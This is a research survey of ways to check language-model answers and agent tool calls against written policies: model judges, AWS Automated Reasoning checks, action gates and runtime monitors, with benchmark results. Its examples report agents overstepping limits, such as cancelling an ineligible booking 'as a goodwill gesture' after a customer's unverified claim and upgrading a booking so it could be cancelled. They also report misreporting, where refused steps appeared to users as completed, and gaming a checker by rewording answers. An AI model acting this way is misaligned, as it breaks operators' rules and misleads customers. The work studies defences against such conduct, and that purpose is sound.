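A second model could compare each text with its facts, but it would have trouble catching additions. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, had people label the texts that two systems wrote from the same 110 sets of facts. Similar shares of the two systems' texts were unfaithful, but a model trained for the task tended to distort or omit facts, while a general model following a prompt tended to add unsupported ones. The language models used as judges were good at finding omissions and contradictions but didn't detect the additions. If Kimi K3 has the same weakness, the rates for added facts in the table above are too low.

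Models have more trouble with long documents than with short records. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Tao, Das and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer requests using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a single unsupported claim or evaded the request. They give December 2025 scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 36.2% for OpenAI's older o3. Newer models may do better.

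The judges that produced these scores were unreliable. On 320 answers that people had also rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 75.9% correctly and GPT-5 judged 71.6% correctly. About 79% of the answers were properly supported, so approving every answer would have been more accurate than using either judge. The published figures imply that Gemini approved about half of the unsupported answers and GPT-5 about a third.

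### Explaining a degree plan

Students also ask why a plan looks the way it does, and a model can invent the reason. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, studied this with a computing degree at Western Sydney University. A solver chooses the plan that best matches the skills needed for a student's preferred job. The degree has six semesters, starting in autumn, and part of one plan looks like this:

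| Subject | Planned in | Taught in | Requires | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming Fundamentals | Semester 2 | Both seasons | None | Yes |
| Programming Techniques | Semester 4 | Spring | Programming Fundamentals | Yes |
| Object Oriented Programming | Not planned | Spring | Programming Fundamentals | No |
| Operating Systems Programming | Semester 5 | Autumn | Either of the two above | Yes |

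The team gave a language model the plan and the degree data and asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3. The model's answer was that the change would break the prerequisites of other subjects. This was false, because the student could take Programming Fundamentals in semester 3, Programming Techniques in semester 4 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 5, and the plan would be just as good. The question assumed there was a reason, and the model generated a false one. Every course in the plan was approved, so a check on the recommendation alone would not have found the error.

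The team's remedy is to put the question to the solver first. The software turns the student's alternative into a constraint and looks for a plan *x* that satisfies it, obeys all the degree rules and is at least as good as the original:

*f*(*x*) ≤ *f*\*,

where *f* measures the distance from the skills the job needs and *f*\* is the original plan's distance. For semester 3 such a plan exists, so the software reports that the student's idea is equally good.

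There is none for semester 4. Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming would have to wait until the next spring (semester 6), and Operating Systems Programming until the following autumn, after the degree has ended. The solver returns a minimal conflicting set, which is a set of constraints that can't all hold but could if any one were removed. Here it contains the student's request and eight degree rules. If a conflicting set includes the condition on *f*, the student's alternative may be legal but would fit the job less well.

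A list of nine constraints is hard to follow, so the software arranges them in what the team calls a graph of reasons. It links two constraints whenever they concern the same decision, such as whether the student takes Programming Techniques in semester 4. The graph is always connected. The conflicting set is minimal, so removing any constraint resolves the conflict. If the graph had separate pieces, each piece could therefore be satisfied on its own. The pieces would share no decisions, so their solutions could be combined to satisfy the whole set, which is impossible. The software also uses a template to write each constraint as a plain sentence, such as "Subject *u* is compulsory", and the language model turns the graph into a paragraph.

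On average, GPT-4o mentioned 84% of the reasons when given the graph and 64% when given the same reasons as an unordered list. In the semester 4 example, it gave all eight reasons from the graph but only three from the list, and replaced the other five with a vague remark that university rules may restrict when students can take certain subjects.

Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how many reasons the model left out, but not how often it added false ones. The model dates from 2024, and the team has not yet tested the explanations on students. Students may find them hard to read, since a standard readability formula estimates that the text requires about 21 years of formal education. A program could instead print the template sentences directly. The text would be stilted, but it would contain every reason and nothing else.

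### How Amazon turns a policy into rules

Templates are less practical when customers can ask anything about a long policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, that translates the model's finished answer into logic to test it. In Policy-as-Logic, by contrast, the solver works out the answer itself.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes software that splits a policy document into passages and uses a language model to translate each one into variables and rules for a constraint solver. If the solver can't read a rule, the software sends the error message back to the model so it can repair the rule. The software then merges the translated passages, treating variables with similar descriptions as one. This risks merging variables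 with similar wording but different meanings, such as "fee before tax" and "fee after tax". A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, too many for most people to check by hand.

The software therefore helps users review the rules. It reports unused variables and contradictions, and it uses a template to display each rule in English, so no language model can misdescribe it. Users can write test questions with the verdicts they expect. The solver can also generate cases whose verdict under the rules is certain. If the policy's owner disagrees with such a verdict, the error must be in the rules, not in the translation of the question.

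### From an answer to a verdict

After a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into one or more pairs of a premise *P* and a conclusion *C*. For example, in "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion is that the visitor can enter.

To catch mistranslations, three models translate the same text independently, and the solver compares the results by meaning, so differences in form don't matter. A translation *T* supports a pair if

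*T* ⊨ (*P* ⇒ *C*) and *T* ⊭ ¬*P*.

The symbol ⊨ means "makes certain", ⇒ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The second condition is needed because an if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Without this condition, a translation that ruled out the premise would support any conclusion. The confidence in a pair is the share of translations that support it, and by default all three must support it. The translations can still agree and be wrong, since three models can misread a sentence in the same way.

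The solver then compares each pair with the policy's rules, *M*, and returns one of seven verdicts. The examples below use the park's prices, which are listed in the next section.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit | A reply of many pages |
| Translation ambiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | "The fee is $38", if the translations disagree on whether that includes tax |
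| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | "The park has a lovely lake." |
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | "As a senior aged 30, you get a discount." |
| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | "The low-season fee before discounts is $40." |
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C* | "The low-season fee before discounts is $37.50." |
| Satisfiable | *M* ∧ *P* makes neither *C* nor ¬*C* certain | "A senior can't get in with $35.40." |

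The symbol ∧ means "and". The software has to test for "impossible" before "invalid" and "valid". If the premise conflicts with the policy, *M* and *P* together entail every statement, including both *C* and its opposite, so the answer would meet the tests for both "valid" and "invalid".

A verdict of "valid" means only that the conclusion follows if the premise is true. If a visitor aged 40 claims to be a senior and the chatbot quotes the senior price, the answer is valid. A service that needs to know the visitor's real age must look it up in its records. The verdict also doesn't cover statements outside the policy's vocabulary. For example, if the policy doesn't mention opening hours, the verdict doesn't cover a false claim that the park closes at noon. The software reports such passages as untranslatable. It also warns about statements that are true whatever the rules say, such as "you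 can enter if you're allowed to enter".

### The park ticket

Bayless and colleagues demonstrate the checks on an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but the park charges a $10 processing fee whenever a discount applies. Visitors can buy credits in packs of five for $3, and each credit pays for $1 of admission. Credits may cover at most half the price, and anyone who uses them gets a discount of no more than 25%. Visitors pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend.

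A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says it isn't. The low-season price is $37.50. Without credits, the 40% discount brings it down to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax makes it $35.75. That is 35 cents too much. With credits, the smaller discount gives $28.125, or $38.125 with the processing fee:

| Credits | Cost of credits | Remaining cash price | Total with tax |
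|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $32.50 | $35.75 |
| 5 | $3 | $33.125 | $39.74 |
| 10 | $6 | $28.125 | $37.54 |
| 15 | $9 | $23.125 | $35.34 |

With 15 credits the visitor can get in, with 6 cents to spare. The visitor can't use 20, because the rules don't let credits cover more than half the price. Using 5 or 10 credits costs the visitor more than using none, so it is easy to conclude wrongly that credits never help. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, both wrongly approved the chatbot's answer.

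The solver returned "satisfiable" with two scenarios, one in which the visitor has no credits and can't enter, and one in which the visitor has 15 credits and can. The chatbot's answer is therefore wrong for a visitor who buys 15 credits, though right for one who buys fewer. A model can use the scenarios to write a better answer because they show the missing condition.

### The test on 522 items

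To measure how often the checks are right, Bayless and colleagues adapted a set of questions and answers about policy documents. They kept 349 correct answers and produced 173 incorrect ones, mostly by removing a condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory conditions. Nobody corrected the rules the software generated. The published counts add up to 1,566 decisions, three per answer, with 1,047 on correct answers and 519 on incorrect ones.

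The checks were compared with model judges and several research systems. MiniCheck and RefChecker split a text into claims and compare each with its source, while Logic-LM translates the problem into logic once and revises the translation if the solver rejects it.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Soundness score | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
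| Automated Reasoning checks | 163 | 13 | 99.2% | 2.5% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| The same with one translation | 332 | 22 | 98.6% | 4.2% | 93.8% | 31.7% |
| Three model judges, all agreeing | 304 | 26 | 98.3% | 5.0% | 92.1% | 29.0% |
| One model judge | 560 | 81 | 94.8% | 15.6% | 87.4% | 53.5% |
| Logic-LM | 212 | 40 | 97.4% | 7.7% | 84.0% | 20.2% |
| MiniCheck | 726 | 150 | 90.4% | 28.9% | 82.9% | 69.3% |
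| RefChecker | 917 | 245 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 78.9% | 87.6% |

The four percentages divide the same counts in different ways. For Amazon's checks:

- soundness score = 1 − 13 ÷ 1,566 = 99.2%, where 1,566 is all decisions;
- false-positive rate = 13 ÷ 519 = 2.5%, the share of incorrect answers that the checker approved;
- precision = 163 ÷ (163 + 13) = 92.6%, the share of approved answers that were correct;
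- recall = 163 ÷ 1,047 = 15.6%, the share of correct answers that the checker approved.

A soundness score means little without the recall and the share of wrong answers in the test. A checker that rejected every answer would have a soundness score of 100%, because it would never approve a wrong one, but its recall would be zero. The score also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A checker that approved every answer would have scored only 67% on this test, where a third of the answers were wrong, but it would score 99% for a chatbot that is wrong once in a hundred answers.

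About 7% of the answers that Amazon's checks approved were wrong, compared with 8% for unanimous model judges, which approved nearly twice as many correct answers. Most of Amazon's advantage in soundness therefore comes from approving fewer answers. Requiring three translations to agree removed 9 wrong approvals but also 169 right ones, so precision fell slightly. The numbers are small, and because each item counts three times, the 13 wrong approvals could come from as few as five items.

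Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 5% of its answers were wrong and the checker's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the approved answers would be wrong.

In a later version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues repeated the test on 563 items. Soundness was 99.4%, the false-positive rate 1.8%, precision 94.4% and recall 14.9%. This time, requiring agreement improved precision, from 92.2% to 94.4%. The first version had said that existing methods could not reach a soundness above 99%, but in the later version a research system called LINC reached 99.9%. LINC made only one wrong approval, but it failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases and its recall was 6.6%.

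An and colleagues acknowledge that errors introduced by editing correct answers may differ from those chatbots make. Both versions also used model judges from 2025. Newer models might judge better, but they might also translate better, which would help Amazon's checks.

### What "99% accuracy" refers to

In the product's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS described this in a blog post as verification accuracy that provides "provable assurance", and repeated the figure in June in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

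Only the soundness score matches that number. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.7% in the first version of the test and 42.4% in the second. Recall, the share of correct responses that the checks detected, was about 15%.

In *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS article for start-ups, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) write that when the system flagged an answer as valid, the flag was correct in over 99% of cases. The paper they refer to for the method reports a lower precision, 92.6% or 94.4% depending on the version. In that paper's test, 13 of the 176 answers that the checks approved were wrong, whereas an error rate of 1% would mean about two.

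They are on firmer ground when they explain that the proof covers only the solver's verdict, not the translation before it.

*PolicyLLM* (2026) reports precision and recall directly. This system also uses language models to turn a written policy into rules, checks the rules with Z3 and applies them to a model's output. It records every decision in a log designed to reveal tampering. On a compliance benchmark, it had the highest recall (0.72) and precision (0.77) of ten methods, but it still missed over a quarter of what it should have found, and nearly a quarter of what it found was wrong. These figures can't be used to rank it against Amazon's checks because the benchmarks differ. On a separate hallucination benchmark, *PolicyLLM* produced no unsupported claims, while other methods had rates of 0.20 to 0.55. The paper cautions that this result is no guarantee for systems in use.

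### Reviewing an airline's rules

Real policies are messier than the test documents. Bayless and colleagues turned Ryanair's refund policy into rules twice, once automatically and once with several hours of human review, and tried both on 62 statements and answers:

| Version | Correct answers approved, of 44 | Incorrect answers approved, of 18 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 11 | 2 | 25.0% |
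| After human review | 20 | 0 | 45.5% |

The verdicts helped the reviewers find mistakes. In one test answer, a passenger denied boarding could get a refund. The checker returned "impossible" because two of the generated rules contradicted each other. One rule refused a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and the other gave a refund to anyone denied boarding. The policy lists the exception in a different section from the general rule, and the software had failed to connect them. In answer set programming, an exception can cancel a general rule, but this solver uses ordinary logic, so the exception has to be written into the general rule.

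Other problems lay in the policy, which offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. It also leaves open what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Only the airline can settle such questions, and Air Canada's dispute over bereavement fares shows that an unclear answer can be costly.

The improvement is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Only about a third of the tests were held out, so the reviewers could have used the others while correcting the rules. The checker approved none of the 18 incorrect answers, but with so few answers, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 15%. Even after the review, it approved fewer than half of the correct answers.

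### Revising rejected answers

An answer that fails the check can go back to the language model with the solver's explanation. For the park, the revised answer might read, "$35.40 is enough if you buy 15 credits." Bayless and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, after people had reviewed the rules. Over three rounds, the share of answers that the checker approved rose from 10.8% to 43.9%. In the later version, it rose from 9% to 46%.

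How often rewriting succeeded depended on the answer's original verdict. Within five rounds, An and colleagues turned 83.3% of the invalid answers and 68.8% of the satisfiable ones into valid ones, but only 24.6% of the ambiguous ones and none of the impossible ones. Rewriting an answer can't help much when the policy's variables are missing or overlap, because the rules need changing. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that automate part of that work.

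These percentages count answers that passed the checker, and some of those may be wrong. A model that revises its text until a checker approves may find a wording that the checker misreads. Some evidence against this comes from 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the source. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's checks approved an answer to one of them. Three model judges, given the same task, unanimously approved answers to nine, and a single judge approved answers to all 14.

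### The price of caution

An and colleagues say the low recall is deliberate, because a wrong approval, such as telling customers they qualify for a loan at 0% interest, can harm many people, while an unapproved answer can be revised or sent to a member of staff. They prefer the soundness score to precision because a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely each one is to end in a wrong approval.

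Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. In the 522-item test, the unanimous model judges approved 141 more correct answers than Amazon's checks and 13 more incorrect ones, so the caution is worthwhile if a wrong approval costs more than about 11 unnecessary referrals to staff. Buliani and colleagues estimate that a reviewer who costs $40 an hour can check 50 answers in that time, or 80 cents each, which puts the threshold at about $9. For a chatbot that is wrong only 5% of the time, the threshold would be about $80 if both checking methods kept the same error rates. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages for one wrong answer, so the extra caution is well justified for questions about refunds, but probably not for questions about a park's opening hours.

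Based on the same figures, the product appears to save less money than AWS suggests. Buliani and colleagues compare $80,000 for having people review 100,000 answers with $13.60 for running the checks on them. But the checks approved only about 11% of answers in the test, and having staff review the rest would still cost about $71,000. Revision could reduce that to roughly $43,000 if it achieved the 46% approval rate in the later version.

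Checking makes users wait longer for a reply. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, whereas Aurora's whole reply took 0.71 seconds. Three rounds of revision require four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time to rewrite the answer. A customer with a simple question may then have to wait for a human agent to confirm an answer that was right from the start.

A company can decide how much of this to impose. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the checks only report findings and don't block anything, so the company's own software has to choose whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. Asking the senior at the park gate about buying credits would be quicker than the alternatives.

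## Refusing actions that break a rule

A person can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but many chatbots now take actions themselves. An agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions in other software. If Mei asks an airline's agent to cancel her flight, the model writes a tool call such as `cancel_reservation("RES123")`, and ordinary code carries it out. If the airline then sells her seat to someone else, correcting the model's reply won't get the seat back.

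The check therefore has to come before the tool runs. An action gate is a check between a model and its tools that refuses any call that would break a rule. It looks up the relevant records, applies the rules, and either passes the call on or returns an error message to the model. Suppose the airline allows a cancellation only if no flight in the booking has departed and at least one of four conditions holds:

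```prolog
may_cancel(B) :- unflown(B), eligible(B).
eligible(B) :- hours_since_booking(B, H), H =< 24.
eligible(B) :- cancelled_by_airline(B).
eligible(B) :- cabin(B, business).
eligible(B) :- insured(B).
```

If Mei booked an economy ticket three days ago without insurance, and the flight is going ahead, the gate refuses the call even if the model has sent her a message that she qualifies. The facts have to come from somewhere other than the model. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates that accept only tool results and the user's messages as evidence. If a gate also accepted the model's own statements, a false statement that Mei had insurance could get the model's call approved.

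### Rules that a gate can't enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules a program can enforce by watching another program and stopping it. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. A rule is a safety property when every sequence of actions that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no further actions can bring the sequence back into compliance.

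"Never cancel a booking after a flight has departed" is a safety property. A sequence of calls obeys the rule until the forbidden cancellation, so the gate can enforce the rule by refusing that call. "Every cancelled booking must eventually get a refund" is not a safety property, because the refund could always come later. No single call breaks this rule, and the gate can't make the agent issue a refund by refusing other calls.

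Refusing calls cannot enforce a rule such as "refund within seven days". The rule is broken at a definite moment, but there is no call to refuse at that moment. Basin et al. refine Schneider's theory to cover events that a monitor can see but not prevent, such as the passing of a deadline.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) compares several kinds of monitor. Schneider's monitor halts the program at the first violation. A suppression automaton drops the offending action and lets the program continue, as most action gates do. An insertion automaton can add actions, so it could issue Mei's refund. But it would need the correct amount and card, and if the record were wrong, it would send the money to the wrong place.

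Researchers also expect a monitor to be sound and transparent. A sound monitor allows only behaviour that obeys the rules, and a transparent monitor doesn't change behaviour that already obeys them. A monitor that refused every call would be sound but not transparent.

### Showing, instructing and enforcing

A developer could also tell the model what it may do. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured how much a gate adds to such instructions. They kept the model and the task rules fixed and varied how the agent received information about the task's progress.

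The agent runs a simulated purchasing project with ten steps, such as choosing a supplier and obtaining an insurance certificate. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway and mentions finished ones again. The agent must carry out each step once, when the user asks for it and its prerequisites are complete. To carry out a step, the agent writes a code from the project brief along with the current work-order number, so a program can score the run without a model judge. The run fails if the agent makes any mistake.

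In the first version, the agent has only the brief and the conversation so far. In the second, it also sees an accurate checklist of finished, blocked and cancelled steps. In the third, software works out which step the user means and adds an instruction, such as a note that the step is already done. The fourth adds a gate that refuses to record a finished, blocked or cancelled step. The table gives the share of 128 runs that succeeded. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

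| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Instruction each turn | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Instruction and gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In one run, an accurate checklist didn't stop the agent from repeating a step. The agent had already obtained the insurance certificate when the user mentioned the paperwork again under a new order number. It replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and obtained the certificate again.

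Some of the gap comes from strict scoring, which counts a step as carried out if the agent quotes the step's code while declining to do it. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting such quotations, the four scores in the first column became 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. The order is the same, but the checklist scores much higher, and the gate's lead over the instruction is no longer statistically significant for this model.

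These scores understate how much the gate depends on the agent to attempt the required steps. On 15-step projects, the 35B model's success fell from 0.97 to 0.26 when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The gate still blocked wrong steps, but the agent left out required ones, and the gate had no way to make it do them.

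Refusals can also lead to false statements. In tests with the 35B model, when the gate reported a refusal only on the following turn, 70 of 86 refused steps appeared to the user as completed. When the software gave notice in the same turn, none of the 89 refused steps appeared as completed.

A gate also depends on accurate information. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the gate's record of the project, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with an average of 0.8 errors per run, and to 0.41 with 1.9. Rewording the user's requests also lowered success, from 1.00 to 0.78 with the gate and from 0.92 to 0.58 with the instruction alone. The software still identified the right step about 97.6% of the time, but over 44 turns that is roughly one mistake per project. The transcript and checklist versions did not get significantly worse, because they had no software that could wrongly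 report an outstanding step as done.

### Where a gate helps and where it hurts

Zhang and colleagues then tried a gate on a benchmark they hadn't built. τ²-bench contains simulated customer-service conversations, and its airline policy warns that the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules. A language model compiled the policy into 16 rules, which the team applied in three ways. All four versions had the full policy in the prompt, and each went through 100 conversations with Qwen3-235B as the agent:

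| Version | Tasks passed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 0.39 | 26 |
| Each record shown with what the rules allow | 0.52 | 4 |
| Forbidden call returned with a warning, but allowed if repeated | 0.49 | 8 |
| Gate | 0.54 | 0 |

The gate's gain of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.26. The last three versions are too close to rank by tasks passed, so the gate's clear advantage over showing or warning is that it let no forbidden change through. With the warning, the agent sometimes gave in to the simulated customer. In one case, it acknowledged that a booking didn't qualify for cancellation but cancelled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture", citing a colleague's verbal assurance.

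Even with the gate, the agent made a change that wasn't in the reference solution in 35% of conversations, compared with 54% without it. The rules allowed these changes, but they were wrong, such as booking a different flight from the one the customer needed. The 35B model made a similar mistake in a purchasing test with real software tools. When a user asked for a blocked step, the model carried out the prerequisites without being asked and then the step itself, and each call was allowed when the model made it.

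On the airline tasks, the gate made no clear difference to the 35B model, whose pass rate was 0.730 without it and 0.755 with it. The 35B model had attempted a forbidden change in only 7 of 200 conversations, compared with 24 of 100 for the 235B model. It usually failed by getting details wrong in permitted changes. Model size was a poor guide to how often a model broke the rules, since a 9B model from the same family attempted forbidden changes in only 3% of conversations.

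The gate blocked none of the 49 changes that the reference solutions required, but the team had already corrected the gate's rules by checking them against such solutions. When a model compiled the policy again without those corrections, the new rules would have blocked 10 of the 49. An airline that skipped such testing could easily turn away customers who qualify.

A gate lowered scores on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent remembers to do things during a simulated week. The agent has to notice a cue in a short scene, and no database records whether the cue has occurred. The gate therefore relied on a language model to recognise cues in the scene, and refused any action whose cue that model hadn't recognised. With the 35B model, it refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due. The F1 score fell from 0.63 with the transcript alone to 0.55 with the gate, while showing the agent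 a list of its tasks raised it to 0.72. All the runs used the same simulated week, so the exact figures may not carry over to other scenarios.

### Soteria: checking the plan first

The main weakness of a gate is that a refusal can leave the agent stuck. To address this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool, and a program verifier called Dafny checks the plan against the rules.

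The rules, which the team calls specifications, cover whole sequences of calls. For example, an agent must confirm that no flight has departed before it cancels a booking:

∀*c* ∈ Cancel ∃*c*′ ∈ NoFlown: *c*′ ≺ *c*, booking(*c*′) = booking(*c*) and result(*c*′) = true.

In words, every cancellation *c* must follow a check *c*′ on the same booking that returned "true". Other specifications trace where a value came from, so an agent can't refund an amount it made up. A language model drafts the specifications from the policy, and people correct them, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. Each tool also gets a contract stating what must be true before a call and what will be true after it.

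A plan is a graph in which each arrow can carry a tool call and a condition, or guard, for taking it. Let Σ(*s*) describe everything that can be true when the agent reaches point *s*. Dafny checks that:

- Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P* for every call, where *g* is its guard and *P* is what its contract requires;
- Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ, which means that at least one way forward is always open;
- the calls on every path to an end point satisfy all the specifications.

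Suppose the plan for Mei looks up her booking, calculates its age, and cancels if it is no more than 24 hours old. The agent can't get stuck, because the plan also covers older bookings. But no path checks whether the flight has departed, so the plan fails the third test. Dafny reports the failed specification, and the model revises the plan, retrying up to eight times. The model can also build plans from tested parts for common procedures. In a trial with GPT-5.4 mini, 65 of 68 plans passed when the model used these parts, compared with 38 of 60 when it wrote each plan from scratch.

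The third test also covers required later actions, which a gate can't enforce. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, Dafny rejects any plan without that step. But the agent can still deviate from an approved plan, so Soteria adds a runtime monitor. Before each call runs, the monitor adds it to the record of past calls and tests the specifications again. If the agent tries to cancel without checking for departed flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent can then follow the remaining steps of its plan, which stay visible throughout. At the end of the task, the monitor looks for required actions that are still missing.

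*LEANGUARD* (2026) offers another way to recover from a refusal. Its software can search for a similar call and prove that the policy allows it, without using the language model.

### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and the command line. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. Figures in brackets exclude tasks in which the agent broke a specification.

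| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, Soteria | Retail, no gate | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, no gate | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0 (34.0) | 60.0 | 27.2 (20.2) | 35.1 | 11.6 (2.3) | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 (28.0) | 62.0 | 37.7 (34.2) | 45.6 | 14.0 (2.3) | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 (30.0) | 70.0 | 38.6 (31.6) | 56.1 | 16.3 (4.7) | 9.3 |
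| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 (52.0) | 88.0 | 53.5 (46.5) | 90.4 | 30.2 (11.6) | 18.6 |

Soteria broke no specification with any model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor enforces the same specifications that the researchers used to count violations. A missing or mistaken specification would affect both the enforcement and the count. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some specifications and added others, so the final set was not fixed in advance.

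The printed specifications still seem to leave gaps. In the sample plan, an insured passenger may cancel only for health or weather reasons, but the corresponding specification requires only insurance. The monitor would therefore allow an insured passenger to cancel after simply changing their mind.

Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a violation. In one airline task, the agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. He et al. count this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But in the version of the benchmark that Zhang et al. used, the reference solution also upgrades the booking before cancelling it.

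A separately written set of rules would provide a better test, as it did for Cao and colleagues' degree plans. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to produce such a set. A language model writes a list of checks and, separately, a model of the whole procedure. A solver then searches for sequences of calls that one allows and the other forbids. Each such sequence points to a possible mistake.

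Task completion is more informative than the violation count because the benchmarks score it independently of Soteria's specifications. Opus completed far more airline and retail tasks with Soteria, but its completion rate on Toolathlon fell from 30.2% to 18.6%. He and colleagues report that Soteria achieves 1.7 times the success rate of the best alternative on average, but that figure excludes tasks with violations and so doesn't reflect this loss. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much harm an agent does when it breaks a rule, for example by failing to read back a file it has written.

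The retail gains come largely from the plan rather than from refusals. Without Soteria, Opus made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, often handing the customer to a human after finding all the necessary information. With a plan that specified the next call, it always made the change, an improvement that a gate could not have produced by refusing calls.

Adding Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks gives a similar picture:

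| Version | GPT-5.4 mini: completed | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: completed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without checks | 54% | 13 | 58% | 27 |
| Plan checked by Dafny | 56% | 10 | 56% | 24 |
| With tested parts | 54% | 12 | 62% | 22 |
| With the runtime monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Checking the plan prevented few violations by itself, since the agent could ignore the plan. The monitor stopped the rest without reducing the number of completed tasks. The team didn't test the monitor without a plan, but it tested AgentSpec, an existing rule-based monitor. Over five runs with GPT-5.4 mini and fewer planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of airline tasks without a violation, and AgentSpec completed 48.0%. The confidence intervals overlap, so a simpler monitor may do nearly as well for that model.

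Planning also raises the cost of conversations, because the agent writes a new plan at every turn. The average cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80 with Opus and from about $0.03 to $0.13 with GPT-5.4 mini. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost with Opus fell from $0.97 to $0.43. Planning with Opus took a median of 2.7 seconds per turn, while the monitor's checks took negligible time.

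### Rules about the conversation

Soteria's monitor has access to the agent's calls but not to what the customer said. Suppose the airline requires a clear "yes" from the customer before the agent books a flight. The booking call is the same whether or not the customer agreed, so a monitor that examines only calls and records must either allow both bookings or block both.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. In their system, PolicyGuard, a second language model reads the whole conversation before any call that changes a record. It goes through a checklist for that tool and either allows the call or tells the agent what is missing. The table compares it with ToolGuard, a gate made of fixed code that sees only the details of the call. The scores are the share of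 50 tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts:

| Agent | No gate | Fixed code | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The fixed code worsened the performance of two of the three agents because it refused too many legitimate changes. PolicyGuard needed to see the conversation. When Kang and colleagues removed it from the input of a simpler version, all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change failed. PolicyGuard's improvement is statistically significant for the three agents together but less certain for each one alone.

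PolicyGuard is a model judge and shares the weaknesses of other model judges. All three agents refused correctly in every attempt at the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. But when simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard refused correctly in only 87.5% of those tasks. Kang and colleagues therefore say that PolicyGuard raises compliance but does not guarantee it.

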